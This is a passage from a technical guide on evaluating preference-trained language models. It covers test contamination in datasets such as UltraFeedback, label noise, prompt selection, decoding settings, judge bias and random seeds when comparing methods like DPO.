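The test examples are the same in every row, so the variation in DDO-RM's lead comes from training. DDO-RM beat DPO with all three seeds, which is encouraging, but both methods score close to the 50% that guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues call the result preliminary and point out that DPO had no reward model to learn from. They don't describe a separate set for choosing checkpoints. They didn't need one if they used the last checkpoint of every run, but if they chose among checkpoints, readers would need to know which examples they used to choose.

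Two papers that both report training on UltraFeedback may use quite different pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* drops examples with more than 2,048 tokens. *TPO* keeps only the prompts, generates new answers with its own starting model, and uses a reward model to pick the best and worst.

### Prompts that appear in both training and test data

Cui and colleagues deliberately included every TruthfulQA question as a prompt in UltraFeedback. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Training a model on the full dataset therefore includes training it on the benchmark's questions, using GPT-4's ratings of the answers. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, YodelJudo asked a model's developers whether they had filtered out these questions, and named two cleaned versions of the dataset, one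 from Allen AI and one from Argilla.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, gives a rule for detecting overlap. A token in a test prompt matches if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that also occurs in a training prompt, and the test prompt overlaps if more than half of its tokens match the same training prompt. The developers treated a training set as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts in any test. The first six rows of the table are their measurements. The last two come from *SmolTulu* (2024), whose developers checked the Tulu 3 preference data after this cleaning, possibly with a slightly different rule.

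| Training data | Test | Test prompts that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | TruthfulQA | 9.2% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| OpenAssistant 2 | AlpacaEval | 18.3% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0% |
| Tulu 3 preference data | AlpacaEval | 1.24% |
| Tulu 3 preference data | TruthfulQA | 0.61% |

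UltraFeedback takes 20,000 of its prompts from ShareGPT, so deleting only the source labelled TruthfulQA may leave some of that benchmark's questions in the dataset. The Tulu 3 developers used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback with 41,635 prompts, about two thirds of the original. They removed all the ShareGPT prompts because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to the release of their conversations, and this accounted for much of the reduction.

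Preference datasets also overlap with tests made of preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that several popular collections contain prompts matching those in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Preference 700K, which combines UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and other datasets, has 15,349 matching prompts. Skywork's own collection of 80,000 pairs had 5,402. The RewardBench team suspected that a language model used to write prompts for Skywork's collection had been trained on the benchmark's prompts. If so, even newly generated prompts can leak test data.

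Overlap doesn't always raise scores. When the Skywork developers removed most of the matching pairs and retrained their 8-billion-parameter model, its average on RewardBench rose from 92.5 to 93.1. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a report on speech models, found that deleting test prompts with an exact match in the training data changed the models' scores but not their ranking. A higher TruthfulQA score doesn't prove leakage either, since DPO training on the cleaned data raised the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's score from 46.8 to 56.1. When two methods train on the same data, part of any advantage from overlap cancels out. The rest probably favours the method that fits its training examples more closely, and could decide a close comparison.

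Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes one prompt template that appears, with small changes, in 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. A random split would put versions of it on both sides of the split. The team removed the near-duplicates and kept each user's conversations on one side. Afterwards, 4.19% of the seven-word sequences still overlapped.

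Researchers can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *RouteLLM* (2024) dropped every test example whose embedding had a similarity of at least 0.95 to a training example. The Tulu 3 developers also tried embeddings, but couldn't reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a different prompt on the same topic. Word matching makes mistakes too, and manual inspection showed that about 23% of the examples flagged by the 13-word filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) were false alarms. Tamine and colleagues describe no check for near-duplicates, so similar prompts could be on both sides of their split.

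### How far to trust the labels

GPT-4 is the only rater behind UltraFeedback's labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites human agreement of 59% to 68% for UltraFeedback and reports that an independent reward model's preferences matched about 75% of the labels. GPT-4 often gave both answers in a pair the same score.

A simple model shows what this does to a comparison. Suppose each pair has a truly better answer, and two raters find it independently with the same probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 68% implies that q is 0.80, and agreement of 59% implies 0.71. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a policy with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

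a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the measured lead of one policy over another is the true lead multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 20% of labels wrong, a true lead of 5 points appears as 3, and a perfect policy would score only 80%. With 29% wrong, the same lead appears as about 2 points, and a perfect policy would score only 71%.

Unlike random errors of this kind, which hide real differences, systematic errors can create false ones. If GPT-4's labels favour a certain style and are used for both training and testing, a policy that learns the style will score higher without giving answers that people prefer. Labels can also disagree without either being wrong. *Helpful or Safe?*, which re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback examples, argues that a single label has to favour one value when helpfulness and safety conflict, and that other choices would be just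 as reasonable.

Label noise doesn't affect the discrepancy that Tamine and colleagues measure. Swapping the labels on a pair reverses the sign of both policies' gaps, so the absolute difference between the gaps stays the same. Researchers can therefore tolerate bad labels if they only want to measure how far two policies differ, but not if they want to know which policy is better.

For the second kind of study, the best remedy is to have several people relabel a sample of the held-out pairs and to report accuracy separately for clear and disputed pairs. A cheaper option is to drop pairs where a reward model's ranking differs from the label. *When Data is the Algorithm* found that doing this to the training data improved results on almost all benchmarks. In a test set, though, this filter would remove hard pairs along with mislabeled ones, and the score would depend on the reward model's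 preferences.

### The stored answers

Preference gaps tend to be larger on datasets with long answers. According to Cui and colleagues, the average answer has 305 tokens in UltraFeedback, 95 in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 37 in OpenAI's summarization data. The same change per token therefore changes an average answer's total about eight times as much in UltraFeedback as in the summarization data, so a discrepancy of 1 could be small on UltraFeedback and large on the summarization data.

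Researchers can check whether length explains a policy's lead by reporting results separately for pairs in which the preferred answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A policy that leads only when the preferred answer is longer may have learned little more than to write long answers.

The stored answers may also be unlike anything the policies would write, especially in an older dataset. The answers in UltraFeedback come from 17 models released in 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Bard, Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. The models were often given an added instruction to behave in a certain way.

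Generating new answers with the starting model brings the examples closer to what the policies write. The *TPO* developers did this for their training data, and Tamine and colleagues did it for one part of their study, sampling 16 answers of up to 64 tokens for each held-out prompt. New answers need new labels, and both studies used reward models to score them. The answers should come from the shared starting model because answers written by one of the two policies would be more probable under that policy than under the other.

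### Examples from the same source or from elsewhere

Held-out examples from the training dataset share its prompt style, its answer-writing models and its rater. Cui and colleagues' reward models show how much this can matter. The researchers trained one version only on UltraFeedback and another on UltraFeedback plus data from three of the four test datasets below. Neither was trained on the fourth, WebGPT.

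| Test dataset | UltraFeedback only | With the three added datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% | +4.3 |
| OpenAI Summarization | 66.8% | 74.0% | +7.2 |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | +5.3 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | +0.1 |

The extra data helped by 4 to 7 points on the three test sets that came from the same sources, but hardly at all on WebGPT. A researcher who had tested only on those three might have concluded that the model had become better at judging answers in general. WebGPT is only one dataset, and its labels may be too noisy for any model to do much better, so the result doesn't show that the added data never helps on other sources.

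If a method scores higher on held-out examples from the training source, that supports the claim that it learns this rater's preferences better on this kind of prompt. To claim that it learns preferences better in general, researchers need examples from other sources, preferably several datasets. Results can differ between the two kinds of test. For example, the implicit reward of DPO policies matched explicit reward models on data similar to the training data but did worse on other datasets. A low score on another dataset is harder to interpret, because its raters may have different preferences.

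Benchmarks with answer keys can show whether preference training helped or harmed particular abilities, but not whether people prefer the answers. *TPO*, for example, trains on UltraFeedback and tests on six families of tasks, including mathematics, science questions and instruction-following.

Lambert suggests that anyone comparing DPO-like methods keep the loss fixed and change the preference dataset. If this changes the results more than changing the loss does, the ranking of the methods may well not hold on other data.

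### Choosing prompts on which the models disagree

Human judgements are expensive, and many are wasted on prompts that both models answer in nearly the same way. Maximum discrepancy competition avoids this by having people compare answers only on the prompts where the two models differ most. Researchers first used the idea to compare measures of image quality, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies it to reward models.

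Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied this method to eight chat models in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. They generated 30,000 prompts for each of four areas, such as writing and coding, and collected every model's answer to each. For each pair of models, they picked the ten prompts whose two answers had the least similar embeddings. They also penalized prompts that resembled ones already picked, because without this rule four of the ten writing prompts were about poetry. Thirteen volunteers judged the answers, and the team converted their judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

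On school mathematics, they compared the resulting ranking of seven models with the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark with known answers. The selected prompts ranked the models correctly except for swapping the bottom two. Ten random prompts per pair did worse, placing the second most accurate model fifth.

Selection also exaggerated the differences between models. The best and worst models were 355 Elo points apart on the selected prompts and only 81 apart on the random ones. Feng and colleagues describe their selected prompts as unbiased. That may be fair for the ranking, but the size of a lead on these prompts is a poor guide to its size on ordinary ones.

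Suppose two policies answer 10,000 prompts. On 2,000 of them the answers clearly differ, and judges prefer policy B's answer 65% of the time. On the other 8,000, judges prefer each policy's answer half the time. A test on the first group alone gives B a win rate of 65%, but its win rate over all the prompts is 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 50% = 53%.

To correct for this, researchers must give every prompt some chance of selection and record what that chance was. If y_i is 1 when B wins prompt i, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and p_i is the probability of selecting that prompt, then

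estimated win rate = (1/N) Σ y_i / p_i,

where N is the number of prompts in the pool and the sum runs over the judged ones. A researcher might have people judge 150 of the 2,000 prompts with different answers and 50 of the other 8,000. The probabilities are 0.075 and 0.00625, so each verdict from the first group stands for about 13 prompts and each from the second for 160. With win rates of 65% and 50% in the two groups, the formula gives 53%.

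Weighting can't correct a design that takes only the top ten prompts, because the rest had no chance of selection. Feng and colleagues wanted a ranking and didn't reweight. Reweighting also reduces the saving in labels. In the example, 50 verdicts determine 80% of the estimate, so the estimate is precise only if nearly all of them are ties.

Computing preference gaps on stored answers requires no new labels, so there is little reason to select examples by how much the models disagree. Selecting them this way would be especially misleading for a discrepancy, which is the average size of that disagreement.

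## How do decoding settings change which model looks better?

Decoding settings can change which policy wins when the policies write new answers, because the settings determine how probabilities become text. They have no effect on preference gaps or any other score on stored answers. By convention, these scores use the probabilities at temperature 1.

### What temperature does to a difference

For every possible next token, a language model computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities at temperature τ:

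P(w) = exp(z_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(z_v / τ)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling. As τ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most probable token, so software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

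Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the first is better. The table shows how often four policies would choose the better answer. Policies A and B give it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and policies C and D give it 0.45 and 0.55.

| Decoding | A (0.6) | B (0.9) | B minus A | C (0.45) | D (0.55) | D minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
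| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 99% | 30 | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 90% | 30 | 45% | 55% | 10 |

A change in the probabilities affects greedy decoding only if it changes which token is most probable. A and B therefore look identical under greedy decoding, although A would choose the worse answer four times as often as B at temperature 1. C and D look like opposites, although their probabilities differ by only 0.1. Temperatures above 1 shrink both differences. At temperature 2, A and B differ by 20 percentage points, and C and D differ by 5.

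If the two policies answer independently and ties count as half a win, the better policy's win rate is 50% plus half the difference in the table. D's win rate against C is 55% at temperature 1, 60% at temperature 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. Over hundreds of prompts, the greedy results would be less extreme because D would gain only on prompts where the two policies have different most likely answers.

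Real answers consist of many such choices, and one different token early on can change everything after it. Greedy decoding may also miss a policy's most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, or "No" with probability 0.4, followed by one particular continuation 90% of the time. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces an answer with probability 0.06, while the most likely "No" answer has probability 0.36. A policy can therefore assign a stored answer a higher probability than the answer it generates with greedy decoding.

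### Truncation, length limits and stop tokens

At temperature 1, a policy occasionally picks a very improbable token, and the rest of the answer may go wrong. Truncation rules prevent this by removing improbable tokens before sampling. Nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest token probability.

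Truncation affects a policy more when its probability is concentrated on one answer. With p set to 0.9 and a temperature of 1, policy B in the example keeps only the first answer and produces it every time. Policy A needs both answers to reach 0.9, so it still produces the first answer 60% of the time, and the difference grows from 30 points to 40. With p set to 0.95, both policies keep both answers and the difference is 30 points again.

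A temperature is hard to interpret without the truncation rule used with it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) sampled a DPO policy at temperatures of up to 1.5 without truncation, up to 1.7 with top-p at 0.9, and up to 4 with min-p at 0.1. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a supervised model continued Shakespeare's sonnets with 20 seeds at each temperature. The lowest temperature, 0.5, gave the worst average similarity to the reference text, and the best results came at around 1.5. According to the paper, top-p at 0.9 kept the text coherent at that temperature.

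On chat prompts, the choice of truncation rule seems to matter less. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) compares six rules on AlpacaEval. Averaged over three instruction-tuned models and three temperatures, win rates range from 13.0% for top-p to 14.8% for the paper's own rule. Top-p's win rate also varied most between the three generation runs, by about two points either way, compared with 0.3 for the new rule. A single model at a high temperature could show a larger effect than these averages do.

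Length limits favour the policy that writes less. Suppose policy A finishes its answer within 512 tokens on 80% of prompts and policy B on 95%. If the judge always prefers a finished answer to a truncated one and is otherwise indifferent, B wins 57.5% of the time because of the limit alone. Raising the limit would remove this advantage, and a judge who likes long answers might then prefer A. Researchers should report what share of each policy's answers reached the limit, since a large difference between the policies means the limit affects the result.

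A policy has to learn to end its answer by generating a special end token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a common mistake that prevents this. Training code fills short examples to a common length with a padding token and ignores that token when calculating the loss. If the code uses the end token for padding, it ignores the real end tokens too, and the trained policy often fails to stop. Two policies trained with different code could then produce answers of different lengths for reasons unrelated to their training methods.

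Huang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and limited the summaries to 53 tokens, the length of the longest human-written reference summary. They also plotted the win rate against the ratio of each summary's length to that of its reference. The plot is useful because one optional training step made the summaries shorter and also lowered the win rate, and the overall win rate doesn't show how much of that drop came from worse summaries and how much from a judge's preference for longer text.

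Some programs apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the prompt or the answer. The penalty also belongs in the reported settings.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a policy samples N answers to each prompt and a scoring model, usually a reward model, picks the one to return. An evaluation that uses this method therefore compares two combinations of a policy and a scoring model.

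With N set to 4, selection shrinks policy B's lead from 30 points to about 3 if the scoring model always scores the better answer higher. Policy A then returns the better answer unless all four samples are the worse one, so it succeeds 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% of the time, and B succeeds almost always. If the scoring model always scores the worse answer higher, a policy returns the better answer only when all four samples are the better one. That happens 13% of the time for A and 66% for B, so the lead grows to 53 points.

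Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, stored 512 answers from each of three language models for each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of N answers. As N grew, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell. The reward model overrates some answers, and a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include one of them.

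The selection score therefore can't show which N is best or which policy gives better answers. Schweisthal and colleagues choose N by estimating the quality of the selected answers from separately observed outcomes. Their cautious rule uses N greater than 1 only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement over ordinary sampling. Researchers comparing two policies should use the same N for both and judge the answers with something other than the selecting model. If the same reward model selects and judges the answers, the win rate partly measures how much each policy benefits from that model's errors.

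### Greedy and sampled results can rank models differently

In 2024, most evaluations used a single answer per prompt, and many researchers gave little weight to whether it came from greedy decoding or sampling. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, tested whether this choice mattered on seven benchmarks. They ran each model once with greedy decoding and then repeatedly at temperature 1 with no truncation, drawing 16 answers per prompt on most of the chat and knowledge benchmarks, 32 on a multiple-choice test, and 128 on the mathematics and programming tests.

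Greedy decoding did better on most tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. Qwen2-7B solved 83.5% of the GSM8K math problems with greedy decoding and averaged 72.0% with sampling. The exception was AlpacaEval 2, on which a judge compares chat answers with those of a fixed opponent. The table shows results for two benchmarks with judged answers. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for answer length.

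| Model | AlpacaEval 2, greedy | AlpacaEval 2, sampled | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 49.6 | 50.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.8 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 17.5 | 18.0 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 23.1 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 34.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 19.1 | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.4 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.6 |

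Sampling raised the AlpacaEval score of every model except Mistral-7B, though most of the gains were under a point. Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's prompts are easier and more often requests for information, whereas more than half of Arena-Hard's concern programming. They didn't test this explanation.

Two models also changed order on Arena-Hard. Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.2 points with greedy decoding and trailed it by 2.3 with sampling. The greedy result was practically a tie, since 0.2 points is about one prompt in 500. The 2.3-point gap with sampling is too large to be generation noise, because each score averages 16 runs whose standard deviation was below one point. With 500 prompts, though, the gap could still be partly due to data noise.

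Song and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO or a related method. On four of the benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, the scores of these versions varied less between sampled runs than the original model's. Preference training seems to have concentrated the policies' probability on fewer answers, much as a lower temperature would.

These models are old, but temperature also affects recent measurements of preference-trained models. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared their reinforcement learning method of the same name with an established one, GRPO. Both methods sample several answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model, but GOPO uses only the ranking of the scores. For the smallest model trained on chat data, a fifth of the way through training, GOPO's win rate was 57% at temperature 0.1, 55% at 0.5 and 47% at 0.9. The paper's main plots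 use 0.5. A team that tested only this checkpoint at 0.9 would have named GRPO the winner, though GOPO's advantage was more consistent at many other checkpoints and the result at a single early one may be partly luck.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports its main win rates at temperature 1. In its additional results, DPO did better as the temperature fell, while PPO, a reinforcement learning method, did worse. A comparison at temperature 1 therefore favours PPO more than one at a lower temperature would. The result doesn't establish a general rule about the two methods, since the sharpness of their models' output distributions also depends on training settings.

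### Pairing a greedy result with sampled runs

Reporting results from both greedy decoding and sampling shows whether a ranking depends on greedy decoding. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics. It proposes a method called RePO and a simpler version, RePO_det, and compares them with DPO and four related methods. The main results use greedy decoding, and an appendix adds five runs with different seeds at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by a 4-billion-parameter model.

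| Method | Greedy | Average of five sampled runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.87 | 87.66 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 88.86 | 77.83 | 1.17 |
| RPO | 90.30 | 79.39 | 0.66 |
| KTO | 90.83 | 91.74 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 90.67 | 88.08 | 0.66 |
| RePO | 90.60 | 89.37 | 0.18 |
| RePO_det | 91.05 | 89.49 | 0.57 |

DPO is last under greedy decoding, one point behind IPO and 2.4 behind RPO, but it leads both by more than eight points under sampling. RePO_det leads KTO by 0.2 points under greedy decoding and trails it by more than two under sampling. The standard deviations are far too small for generation noise to explain these changes.

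Sampling didn't lower IPO's score on every benchmark. On the harder MATH benchmark, the score rose from 58.4% to 59.6%, so researchers can't correct a greedy result by subtracting a fixed amount for each method. Kim and colleagues warn that the two sets of absolute scores may differ, but they describe the comparisons as robust to sampling. The comparisons are robust to noise within one setting, but the ranking changed between the two settings, at least on GSM8K.

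The appendix covers only mathematics, and the paper reports only greedy results for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so the effect of sampling on its judged win rates is unknown. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RePO's win rate on AlpacaEval was 60.1%, against 55.8% for KTO. That 4.3-point lead is larger than any change between greedy and sampled results in Song and colleagues' AlpacaEval data, but the GSM8K figures show that methods can respond very differently to sampling.

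Five sampled runs also show how much a user's experience would vary, which one greedy run can't. The number of answers to sample per prompt depends on how much of the total uncertainty comes from generation.

### One setting for every policy, or one for each

Most researchers use the same decoding settings for every policy. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for example, every model answers the same 805 AlpacaEval instructions with greedy decoding and a limit of 1,024 new tokens, and a judge compares its answers with those of the model before preference training. According to the paper, greedy decoding makes differences attributable to the learned policy instead of decoding noise. Greedy decoding does remove sampling variance, although *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) observed that greedy output can still vary slightly between runs.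 The differences are still specific to greedy decoding, and the same policies might rank differently at another temperature.

Using the same settings for every model in a paper doesn't make its results comparable with those in other papers. *Icon²* (2025) runs AlpacaEval 2 at temperature 0.7 with a repetition penalty of 1.05 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. For MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, it follows the official rules, which set a different temperature for each question category.

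The alternative is to tune the settings for each model separately. *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a system for analysing public data, tuned the temperature of five language models on a held-out set and chose 0.5 for GPT OSS 120B, 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.0 for the other three. No single temperature would have been best for all five under the paper's criterion, which balanced quality against consistency.

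There is a good argument for tuning when we want to know what a training method has taught a model. Suppose training only doubles policy A's logits, producing policy B. By the temperature formula, B at temperature 1 is identical to A at temperature 0.5. In the two-way example, a policy that chose the better answer 55% of the time would now choose it 60% of the time. A comparison at temperature 1 would show an improvement, but lowering A's temperature would have produced the same one. With greedy decoding, or with a well-chosen temperature for each policy, A and B would tie.

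The improvement is real for someone who has to run both policies at temperature 1. A shared setting suits a product team that has already fixed its settings, and it also takes less compute and is harder to manipulate. Tuning decoding settings, like tuning training settings, can favour a team's own method, so researchers should try the same list of settings for every policy and choose among them using prompts kept out of the final comparison. They also need a fixed opponent, such as stored answers from the reference model, because a policy's win rate against a rival changes with the rival's temperature.

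A sensible default is to make the main comparison at one shared setting, chosen in advance to match the intended use, and to repeat it at two or three other temperatures. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) plots win rates across temperatures, with a standard deviation at each. If one policy leads at every temperature, tuning the decoding settings for each policy is unlikely to change the conclusion. If the leader changes, the researchers should tune those settings separately for each policy and report both the shared-setting and tuned results.

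When a model runs on a provider's servers, researchers can set only what the provider's interface accepts. This may not include the temperature or a seed, and providers can change it between versions. If the temperature is fixed, researchers can sample the model repeatedly and report the average, along with the model version and the date. Schweisthal and colleagues note that such interfaces typically return text without token probabilities. Without those probabilities, researchers can't calculate preference gaps on stored answers, so they can compare models only by win rate on generated answers.

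### A fixed pool of answers

Researchers can avoid decoding differences between policies by having every policy choose from the same answers. Tamine and colleagues did this to compare all 512 combinations of their nine data sources, including the combination with no sources. If they had generated answers instead, they would have needed about 262,000 per base model, one from each combination for each of their 512 test prompts.

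Instead, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the base model, the model before preference training, with fixed seeds and a limit of 64 new tokens. That makes 8,192 answers for each base model. They then calculated a score for each answer under each combination of sources, and selected the answer with the highest score. The score s for a combination S is

s(y) = ln π₀(y) + Σ_{i in S} [ln π_i(y) − ln π₀(y)],

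where π₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y and π_i(y) is the probability under a policy trained only on source i. Three reward models rated the selected answers. Because the pool is the same for every combination, a difference in the ratings can only come from a difference in which answers the combinations selected.

The pool contains only answers sampled from the base model. If the base model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, a pool of 16 samples has a 15% chance of containing at least one. If it gives that kind 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. Training might make such answers common, but the pool would usually have none for the policy to select. The pool would also miss new faults, such as repetition that starts after training.

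The 64-token limit restricts the result further, because the average UltraFeedback answer is almost five times as long and a 64-token answer is often just an opening. The selection also uses total log-probabilities, which tend to favour short answers. A policy that samples freely won't always produce its most probable answer, even among the 16.

Tamine and colleagues state that their scores don't give them a policy that can generate text. To choose the next token, they would have to add up the scores of every complete answer that could follow each candidate. The simpler method of combining the separately trained policies' next-token probabilities and rescaling them at each step gives a different distribution. Suppose the two possible first tokens, A and B, have equal combined weights, and the combined weights of all continuations add up to 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. The complete answers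 then imply a probability of two thirds for A, whereas the simpler method gives one half.

A fixed pool is a good way to compare how policies rank plausible answers, especially when there are too many policies to generate from, but it can't replace a win rate on the policies' own answers.

### The judge has settings too

A judge that reads two answers together may favour one because of its position. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) cites earlier work that identified twelve biases in language-model judges, including position bias. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this bias, because one answer still has to come first.

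Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 10% of prompts regardless of quality and judges the rest correctly. If policies A and B are equally good and B's answer always comes first, B wins 55% of the time. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts brings this back to 50%. If B's true win rate is 60%, the average is 59%, so this method removes the advantage of coming first but slightly understates a real difference. Putting the answers in random order needs half as many judgments and also removes the advantage on average, but leaves some extra noise. Reward models that score each answer separately, like the one Khorasani and colleagues used, have no order to correct for.

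The judge's temperature also matters. Greedy decoding makes a judge's verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Yamauchi and colleagues had two language models score answers from 1 to 5 and measured how well the scores correlated with human scores. They compared one greedy score with three ways of combining five sampled scores.

| Judge | Greedy | Most common of five | Median of five | Average of five |
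|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

The average agreed best with human ratings for both judges. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that an average can reflect a judge's uncertainty, for example by giving 4.5 when the sampled scores are split between 4 and 5, whereas the other methods usually give a whole number. Averaging could also preserve uncertainty in verdicts on pairs. A judge that gives B a 55% chance of being better on every prompt would pick B every time under greedy decoding, but 55% of the time on average when sampled. The experiment covered only scores for single answers, so the size of any benefit for win rates is unknown.

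The judge's instructions had a larger effect than its decoding settings. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the scoring criteria, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.666 to 0.591, more than twice the loss from greedy decoding. It fell to 0.638 without a reference answer and to 0.487 without either. When the judge had both the criteria and a reference answer, asking it to explain its reasoning first made almost no difference. A team with a limited budget should therefore write clear criteria before paying for repeated verdicts.

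Changing the judge can also shift every result. *Beyond Truncation* gives win rates from two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, for four of its decoding rules. The rates were four to five points lower with GLM-5.2, which is more than the difference between any two rules. The paper's own rule came first with both judges, but another rule, Top-H, ranked second with one and last with the other.

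## What does fixing a random seed reproduce?

After choosing the examples, decoding rule and judge, researchers usually fix the random seeds so that a second run of the same program gives the same result. A program that starts from the same seed draws the same random numbers in the same order. Whether this reproduces a whole comparison depends on which parts of the program use the seed and on the computer's arithmetic, which can change a model's answers even when nothing in the program is random. A repeatable result also isn't necessarily typical, because a fixed seed repeats only one set of random draws.

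### One number for many random draws

A comparison can involve up to seven kinds of random draw.

| What the seed controls | When the draw takes place |
|---|---|
| Starting values of new weights | Training adds weights, such as adapters |
| Order of the training data | Nearly always; the order also determines which examples the policy sees if training stops early |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training | The training settings include dropout |
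| Answers sampled during training | The method trains on the policy's own answers, as in reinforcement learning |
| Answers sampled for the test | The temperature is above 0 |
| The judge's verdicts | The judge samples its output, or the program shuffles the order of the two answers |
| The draw of test examples | The researchers test on a random subset |

It's best to use separate seeds for choosing the test examples, training the model and generating the test answers. If one seed controls all three, changing it to get a second training run also changes the test, and the researcher can't tell which change moved the score. Tamine and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed set of test examples.

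Giving two policies the same sampling seed does very little to make their answers comparable, though researchers sometimes do it for that reason. To sample a token, a program can draw a number between 0 and 1, then go down the list of possible tokens, adding up their probabilities until the total passes that number. Suppose the draw is 0.47 and the list starts with "It", followed by "The". Policy A gives "It" a probability of 0.50, so it writes "It". Policy B gives "It" 0.45 and "The" 0.35, so it writes "The". Both policies then use the same second random number, but they are now choosing the next word after different first words, so the shared numbers no longer make their answers alike.

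Two very similar policies soon produce different text, even with the same seed. If they have a 98% chance of picking the same next token whenever their texts have matched so far, they have a 36% chance of agreeing on the first 50 tokens and less than a 2% chance of agreeing on the first 200. Sharing a seed is harmless, but the two answers are paired only by their prompt. Running one policy twice with the same seed and settings adds no information, because it produces the same sample again.

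A sampling seed can also fail to reproduce the answers of a single policy. Programs usually process several prompts together in a batch, and if one random number generator serves the whole batch, each prompt's random numbers depend on the other prompts in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a remedy in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Each request has its own seed, which SGLang uses to calculate a random amount for each token. It adds these amounts to the tokens' logits and chooses the token with the highest total. The amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes this method equivalent to ordinary sampling, and the same logits and seed always give the same token.

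### Three seeds, one result

Changing the training seed does not always change a model's score. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO using seeds 42, 123 and 456, and it solved 51.18% of the GSM8K problems each time.

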